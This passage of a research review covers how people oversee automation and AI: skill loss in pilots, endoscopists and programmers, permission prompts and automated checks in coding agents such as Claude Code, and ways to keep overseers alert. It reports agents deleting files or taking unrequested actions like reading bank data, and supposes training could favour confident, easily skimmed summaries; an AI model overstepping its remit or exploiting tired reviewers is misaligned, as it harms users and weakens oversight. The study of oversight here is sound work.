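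Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to prevent the consequences. During the third fault, which resembled the one that began the Air France 447 accident, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said their training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

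Every two minutes or so, an experimenter had asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about something else. If so, overseers could practice their skills by watching attentively. But the correlations come from 16 people on a single day, and less capable pilots may simply daydream more.

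The study's more basic limit is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers. Some may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings, and three of the 16 did not recall much training in it. The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and gave no advice, whereas a real colleague might have caught many of the errors. The results fit the 1971 experiment, which did measure a decline, but they can't show on their own how much skill the pilots had lost because of automation.

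### Recent practice and fine control

Two larger studies examined hand-flying more closely and found that it gets worse without practice. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Each flew a simulated approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then had to abandon the landing because of low cloud. An examiner judged that 78 percent flew to the standard the airline wanted and the other 22 percent were tolerable but notably weaker.

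The pilots' recent practice predicted how well they did, but their total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month (the range was zero to ten) held their speed more steadily (r = −0.44 between approaches and variation in speed). Pilots with more hours in older, less automated aircraft moved the controls somewhat differently but did not follow the intended path more accurately.

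A correlation of that size means that recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the differences in how well pilots held their speed. Ebbatson compared practice with dozens of measures, so a few of his weaker correlations are probably due to chance, but this one is unlikely to be (p = 0.001). It is less certain that practice caused the better performance because, as he points out, pilots have some choice in how often they fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more.

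The second study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), reduced this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. In it, 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline flew a simulated instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or time since flight school.

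*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a further analysis of the same flights, reports that the short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month and the long-haul pilots two to four. The long-haul captains averaged almost 15,000 flight hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers, but this experience did not make up for having made fewer recent landings.

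However, the short-haul pilots used an Airbus A320 simulator, while the long-haul pilots used one for the larger A340. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft may explain part of the difference. Both fleets were also highly automated, and long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot. The study is therefore better evidence that skill fades without practice than that automation causes it to fade.

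These findings are compatible with the 747 pilots' good handling, because a pilot can become less precise without becoming dangerous. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while the other two studies measured small ones. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), however, Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

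### What regulators ask of airlines

Regulators now ask airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. The main American guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals occasionally, and perhaps entire flights. Pilots should practise with different parts of the automation off, including the flight director. The captain should judge when this is safe, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

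American rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and taking off with a simulated engine failure. In non-binding guidance, the FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that passing them may not reveal their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected problems that test pilots' thinking as well as their handling. This advice is consistent with Casner and colleagues' results, in which the worst errors were mental.

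The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The pilot studies suggest that more recent practice is better, but none of them identifies how much is enough, so they don't support a specific quota.

European regulators are more cautious than the FAA. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. But it contrasts its position with the FAA's and asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height.

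The caution is reasonable, because a pilot who practises on a real flight accepts a small risk now to reduce a larger one later, and nobody has measured either risk well. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) also reports a practical obstacle. Respondents from just over 20 airlines said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations. They also said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, which, if this is true in general, means that the least skilled pilots are doing the least to improve.

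### Endoscopists before and after AI

Autopilots work in takeover mode, so the studies of pilots don't show whether people keep their skills better when a machine only advises them. The most direct evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

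*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

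Among 19 experienced doctors, the share of unaided colonoscopies that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), or one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for other differences between the colonoscopies.

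According to The Hospitalist, once the system was in place, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, which made it harder for doctors to use the AI only for difficult cases. But the comparison that matters here, between the months before and after the AI was introduced, was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation, a longer trend or a change in the patients could also explain the fall. A stronger study would also have followed, over the same six months, similar centres that did not introduce AI.

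Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that constant use of AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, Scientific American reports. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen may also search less actively when the marks are missing. The detection rate doesn't show whether doctors lost skill or made less effort. Reduced effort would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but a reminder or an incentive might restore effort at once.

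Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. There are few so far, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical literature on deskilling from AI, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a Norwegian trial, also describes the evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce. It adds that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on whether the AI improves detection as much as earlier randomised trials suggested.

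One study of beginners points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. A system that marks growths a trainee has overlooked could well teach her what to look for. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

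### Learning to program with AI help

In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Randomising can separate the effect of AI on learning from differences in talent. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They all used Trio to complete two short tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or finished code, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just used.

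The AI group scored 50 percent on average, and the group without AI scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how the library worked. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

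Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it generally scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65 percent or more. But the participants chose their own approach, and those keener to learn may have asked more questions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the two randomised groups.

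Nobody in the trial knew the library beforehand, so it measured failure to learn a skill rather than loss of one. It also covered a single session, and people who use an assistant for months might catch up or fall further behind. There is much less evidence that experienced programmers lose old skills. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a graduate student said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI, but that is one person's impression.

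Failure to acquire a skill may be a more serious long-term problem for oversight than losing one, because a refresher course can revive a lost skill but does little for someone who never learned it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the knowledge they need to step in when the AI fails. Casner and colleagues raise the same concern about pilots. The 747 pilots in their study had all practised extensively without an autopilot or flight director early in their training, and they warn that their reassuring results on handling may not hold for pilots who get less of that practice.

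### What advice preserves and what it replaces

Advisory mode seems to preserve the skills a person still uses, but it can erode the ones the advice replaces. The Polish doctors still guided the camera themselves, but the AI took over part of the search, and they got worse at searching. Giving a person the final decision does not by itself keep her in practice. In Manzey's life-support experiment, students who only approved repairs got slightly worse at controlling the system by hand.

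The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but limited. The Polish researchers did not measure how well the doctors handled the camera, so the study can't show that the doctors kept this skill. The life-support experiment lasted only a few hours, too short for an established skill to decay. A proper test would randomly assign experienced people to work with or without advice for several months, then measure both their handling and their diagnosis without advice.

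Disuse doesn't fully explain which skills the pilots lost. Autopilots had taken over most of their handling as well as their navigation, but their handling skills declined much less. The pilots still practiced handling for a few minutes on most flights, and well-learned hand-eye skills fade slowly. Searching, diagnosing and keeping track of a procedure seem to fade faster, and advice usually replaces these skills. A person who relies on an adviser can therefore keep her manual skills while losing the knowledge she needs to judge whether its advice is right.

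### Which skills can people afford to lose?

People have always let skills lapse when a machine made them unnecessary, usually with good reason. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand. The same argument could apply to the 747 pilots, who did badly at a navigation method none of them still used. If the flight management computer hardly ever fails, and air traffic controllers can guide an aircraft when it does, airlines might do better to spend the training time on something else.

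The objection is right about some skills, but the skills an operator needs depend on what she has to do when the machine fails. If she is the fallback in the chemical plant, she has to diagnose the fault and steady the reactor by hand. If she only approves the computer's proposals, and the plant can shut itself down safely, she may never need to work the valves. But she must still be able to tell a failing pump from a broken sensor in order to recognise a bad proposal.

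Even if a hospital always keeps the AI on, its doctors need to search well for growths themselves, because they have to find the ones the AI misses. A programmer who reviews AI-written code may not need to remember every command in a library, but she does need to find errors, which was the AI group's greatest weakness in Anthropic's trial.

Some of the 747 pilots' mistakes also had little to do with old-fashioned navigation. Pilots have to keep track of the aircraft's position and compare instruments that disagree even when they are supervising a modern autopilot. An airline that stopped teaching radio-beacon navigation would still need pilots who can recognise a false airspeed reading.

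## How do people oversee AI agents that ask permission or act alone?

Programmers who review AI-written code increasingly have to supervise the agent that writes it too. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor read and edit a project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. A command that runs the project's tests is usually harmless, but one that deletes a folder or uploads a file of passwords can do damage that doesn't show in the code and may be impossible to undo.

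Programmers can oversee an agent's actions in two ways. In approval mode, the agent stops and asks for permission before each action. In takeover mode, the programmer lets the agent run and interrupts it when she sees something wrong. Permission settings can combine the two. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who always lets an agent read her calendar but makes it ask before sending an invitation.

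### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless.

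Claude Code can also show the user a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, so people are willing to refuse an agent. But a programmer can reject a plan, even a safe one, just because it isn't what she wants, whereas to reject a command she has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Plans also come once, at the start, while prompts can interrupt her dozens of times when she is thinking about something else.

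Reviewing an agent's plan can't replace reviewing its commands, because the agent may carry out a sensible plan with a destructive command that wasn't in the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one that allowed any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how risky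 automatic approval is.

Settings can also misrepresent what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If a programmer clicks "don't ask again" at the fortieth prompt, the agent will treat the click as permission whether she has decided that the command is safe or just wants the prompts to stop.

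### One dangerous command

To measure whether people read the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on a coding task in a project set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

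Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Testers who saw it early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The artificial project makes the low average hard to interpret. Nobody had a personal stake in the files, so some testers may have recognised the danger and assumed it didn't matter, like the drivers on Volvo's test track who guessed that a collision would be harmless. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. Its announcement doesn't give examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. An independent team should repeat the study, but it would have to find a very different result to show that prompts reliably stop dangerous commands.

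The decline from 17 to 5 percent has at least three possible explanations. One is a vigilance decrement, since testers who had answered 50 prompts had probably also been working for longer. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused ordinary commands, which we would need to know to tell whether they had become worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3 percent of ordinary commands early in the session, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.9. If they still refused 3 percent later on, it would have fallen to about 0.2, and they would hardly have been telling dangerous commands from safe ones. But if they refused only 0.5 percent later on, their sensitivity would not have changed, and they would only have become readier to approve commands.

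The second explanation is that testers learned to expect harmless commands. A simple rule estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n attempts as 1/(n + 2). By this rule, the chance that the next command is harmful is one in seven after five harmless prompts and one in 52 after 50. A tester who reasoned this way would demand stronger evidence of danger as the session went on, even if she stayed just as alert.

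The third possible explanation is that the two groups contained different people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show that any individual got worse. Testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. This would explain the whole decline only if people who would catch the command were more than three times as common among those who saw it early. Choosing the timing at random would have made such a difference unlikely, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

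An experiment could separate these explanations by randomizing when the dangerous command appears and giving some testers prompts twice as often as others. If performance depended on time rather than the number of prompts, the faster group would do no worse than the slower one after half an hour. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) still left for future research the hypothesis that people check less closely as prompts accumulate.

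### Do fewer prompts get more attention?

If people approve dangerous actions because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands, including emails and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

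One group had to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model had cleared eight of the necessary actions in advance, and participants decided on the rest. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked |
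|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated check first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The second group saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions nobody had requested, but blocked no more of these actions than people who answered all 18 prompts. The third group blocked the fewest. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

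This result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will bring closer attention, but it isn't a good test of approval fatigue. The study took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Participants may also have liked some of the extra actions. In the first group, 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The third group also wasn't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.

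People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its commands carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often gave such approvals, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

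These are developers' own reports, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. Wu and colleagues suggest that code gets more scrutiny because a developer can read a finished change and return to it later, whereas to judge a command she has to predict its effects in the middle of another task. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code also reported looking more closely at several sensitive kinds of action.

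### Letting the agent run

Experienced users more often let an agent act without asking permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

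Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. This may be true, but their more frequent interruptions don't show that they catch a larger share of errors, because the data don't include how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose that new users face 6 such turns in 100 and interrupt 5 of them, while experienced users take on harder tasks, face 18, and interrupt 9. Experienced users would interrupt almost twice as often, but their detection rate would be 50 percent, compared with 83 percent for new users.

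Switching off approval prompts can also raise the number of interruptions, because a user who can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways, since people who dislike working with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to errors. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19 percent, users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57 percent said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed. They were more likely to name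 a misunderstood task as a reason (65 percent) than a risky or destructive command (34 percent).

Interruptions can become rarer because the agent has improved and needs less help, as well as because people are watching it less closely. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

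Most turns are too short for attention to fade much, with a median of about 45 seconds. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than it took Mackworth's observers to start missing signals. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The user can then watch less closely, but as with the driverless taxi that asks for advice, this helps only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

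### "Looks fine to me"

Users can also let the agent finish and then check the result. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it. One said they didn't look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. A third checked closely at first, then stopped once the AI seemed to be doing a good job.

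Some of them knew at the time that they were lapsing, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. They also said a long exchange with an agent could involve very little thought if they only answered "yes" or "no", or told it to fix whatever had failed. A dozen people's memories can't show how common such lapses are, but they suggest that the amount of interaction is a poor measure of oversight.

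In a follow-up experiment, 36 people each used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. Before handing in a task, they had to run basic checks that they knew did not cover every requirement. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that these checks missed. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39 percent). When they did not, they still usually rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

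Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often ran the wrong ones. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings and still accepted a false diagnosis.

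Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that people need to understand the work itself to oversee an agent well, and that practice in using agents doesn't replace that understanding.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs a larger test.

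### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce one another, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each action, following a plan and reading output that arrives faster than she can review it. She copes by taking shortcuts and leaving more of the thinking to the agent. She then gets less practice in the reasoning needed to judge its work, so she depends on it more.

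They also describe how this could affect the agents, though they don't document a case of it. Developers may train or evaluate agents partly on what users approve. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could favour such summaries, which would make careless approval even easier.

The figures for Claude Code suggest that approvals would be a poor training signal. If people approve 97 percent of ordinary commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, as the testers did, a safe command is only about 1.1 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one. Refusals are more informative, since a dangerous command is about 4.5 times as likely to be refused as a safe one. The approval rates come from different groups of people, so these ratios are rough.

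Supervising agents seems to be hard work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

There is less evidence that overseeing agents does lasting harm. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of people who used AI to do their work, such as writing essays, rather than people whose job was to check the AI. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and compare them with similar people who did other work.

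Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Claude Code's users do adapt, by moving from approving actions to interrupting them, but nobody has measured whether they catch more mistakes as a result.

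### When software answers the prompts

Companies have begun to replace most permission prompts with an automated check. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its check, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI had already added a similar option to Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions in the user's place (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Cursor made such a check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

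In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as reading files go ahead immediately. A second AI model reviews the riskier ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user wanted. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

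This is a move from advisory towards takeover mode by the inaction test, because the agent now keeps working when its user goes to lunch. The user is a fallback, and the request for her approval after repeated blocks resembles a takeover request. She may know little about what led up to it, like a driver who has been reading. If the automated check wrongly allows an action, she gets no request.

Anthropic's study of testers also shows what each safeguard would have caught, because the automated check reviewed the same 1,053 commands:

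| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check blocked 89 percent of the commands. Asking these testers for permission as well would have stopped only six more, raising the total to 89.6 percent. With reviewers like these, the automated check is far safer than the prompts it replaces.

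Evidence from real sessions is similar but less clear. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample.

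The new default suits the habits of most users better than those of the most careful ones. Someone who reads every command might do much better than the testers, and Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such users. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode can also cause mode confusion. While it is on, Claude Code ignores the user's broadest permission rules, because they would let commands skip the automated check. It applies those rules again when the user switches to another mode. A programmer who once allowed every Python program, and has since got used to the check, could switch modes without realising that those programs are no longer reviewed.

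## What keeps overseers alert?

An automated check like Claude Code's spares people most of the prompts, but someone still has to catch what the check misses. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the advice from influential studies on keeping supervisors engaged. About 70 percent or more of the studies recommended supporting the supervisor's understanding of the system or making better use of her surroundings. Fewer than about 5 percent recommended avoiding the supervisory job altogether.

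Much of this advice has never been tested well, and a remedy for one kind of lapse can fail to prevent another. For example, a camera that warns drivers when they look away from the road can't help a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere.

### Taking the controls back for ten minutes

Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, mainly to preserve their skill. Manual control may also make them better monitors afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine gauges. Everyone worked for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, all participants took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who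 had been monitoring poorly did so. The remaining participants left the automation on throughout.

All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had received it detected significantly more. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show why detection improved. Handling the gauges may have reminded people how the gauges behave, or the change of task may have broken the monotony.

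Engineers call such arrangements adaptive automation, because the division of work changes during the task. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, since too little work can be as harmful as too much. Choosing when to switch is difficult, because a system that waits for the operator's performance to drop will act too late. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) therefore studied whether workload, fatigue and trust could predict how well people in simulated air traffic control would cope when their automation failed.

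Automatic switching can also cause mode confusion. A fixed timetable is safer in this respect, because the reactor's operator would know that she controlled the cooling from ten o'clock until ten past. The drawback is that a person does the work less accurately than the computer for part of the shift, which was a ninth of the time in the 1996 experiment. This remedy suits takeover mode. In advisory mode, the nearest equivalent is to handle some cases with the advice switched off, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee AI agents but don't test.

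### Letting trainees see the machine fail

People check a machine more carefully after experiencing its failures than after only being told it can fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hueper and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could make mistakes. The first group later checked the aid more thoroughly, but about a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. A 2006 analysis by the same researchers suggested that the training did not make people check the system more while the aid was reporting no fault.

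Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid gives no alarm for a fault. During training, half of the 23 students experienced this with two of ten faults, while the other half were only warned that failures might occur. In the test, the aid correctly detected nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so after one real failure the warned students did almost as well as the others.

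At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it. The two groups did about equally badly. Students who had learned not to rely on the aid's alarm still relied on its diagnosis. Trainers therefore have to show every important kind of failure. A reactor operator who has practised only with alarms that fail to sound may still cut the feed when a broken sensor causes the computer to give a wrong diagnosis.

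*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts for months. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early wrong diagnosis made students check more of the necessary readings for the rest of the session (97.4 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not had one). The number who accepted a later wrong diagnosis is less reassuring:

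| Right diagnoses just before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 accepted it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 accepted it | 2 of 22 |

After 20 right diagnoses, the advantage had almost disappeared. There were so few errors that this could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to repeat the training. Experiencing failures is useful for both modes, because missed alarms prepare people to take over and wrong diagnoses prepare them to judge advice.

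### Planting faults on purpose

Airports expose their screeners to simulated threats during ordinary work. The X-ray machines at many checkpoints insert stored images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of real bags. If the screener doesn't react in time, the machine displays a message that she missed a test image.

The method exists because real weapons are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes later research that used a simulated baggage search. When 98 percent of the bags contained a target, people reported more targets that weren't there.

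In both cases, people had changed how much evidence they required. Planted weapons should therefore make a screener more willing to stop a bag, but they won't necessarily make her better at recognising a weapon unless she learns from the feedback what she missed.

The invented figures for the reluctant plant operator show how planted faults could increase false alarms. Suppose the planted faults bring her criterion (c) back from 0.5 to 0 and leave her sensitivity (d′) at 2. She would catch 84 percent of real faults instead of 69 percent, but she would also raise the alarm for 16 percent of normal readings instead of 7 percent. If one reading in 1,000 came from a real fault, she would raise about 600 extra false alarms for each extra fault she caught. That many false alarms might be tolerable at an airport, where searching a bag takes only a few minutes, but not at a plant that shut down at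 every alarm.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. An overseer who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's study of testers shows that planting is feasible, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study measured attention but not whether planted commands improve it. Managers would also need many tests to judge one person, because someone who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate below 60 percent or above 90 percent.

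Planting faulty proposals to keep overseers alert suits advisory mode better than takeover mode, because software can block a planted proposal even if the person approves it. In takeover mode, a similar test could create a real danger, such as a carmaker steering a customer's car towards a wall to see whether she reacts.

### Asking the driver a question

A little extra work might help a driver who supervises a partially automated car if she is bored, but not if watching has exhausted her. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen tested these predictions on 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive. An oncoming car appeared every two seconds, and participants had to press a key when one crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 cars did.

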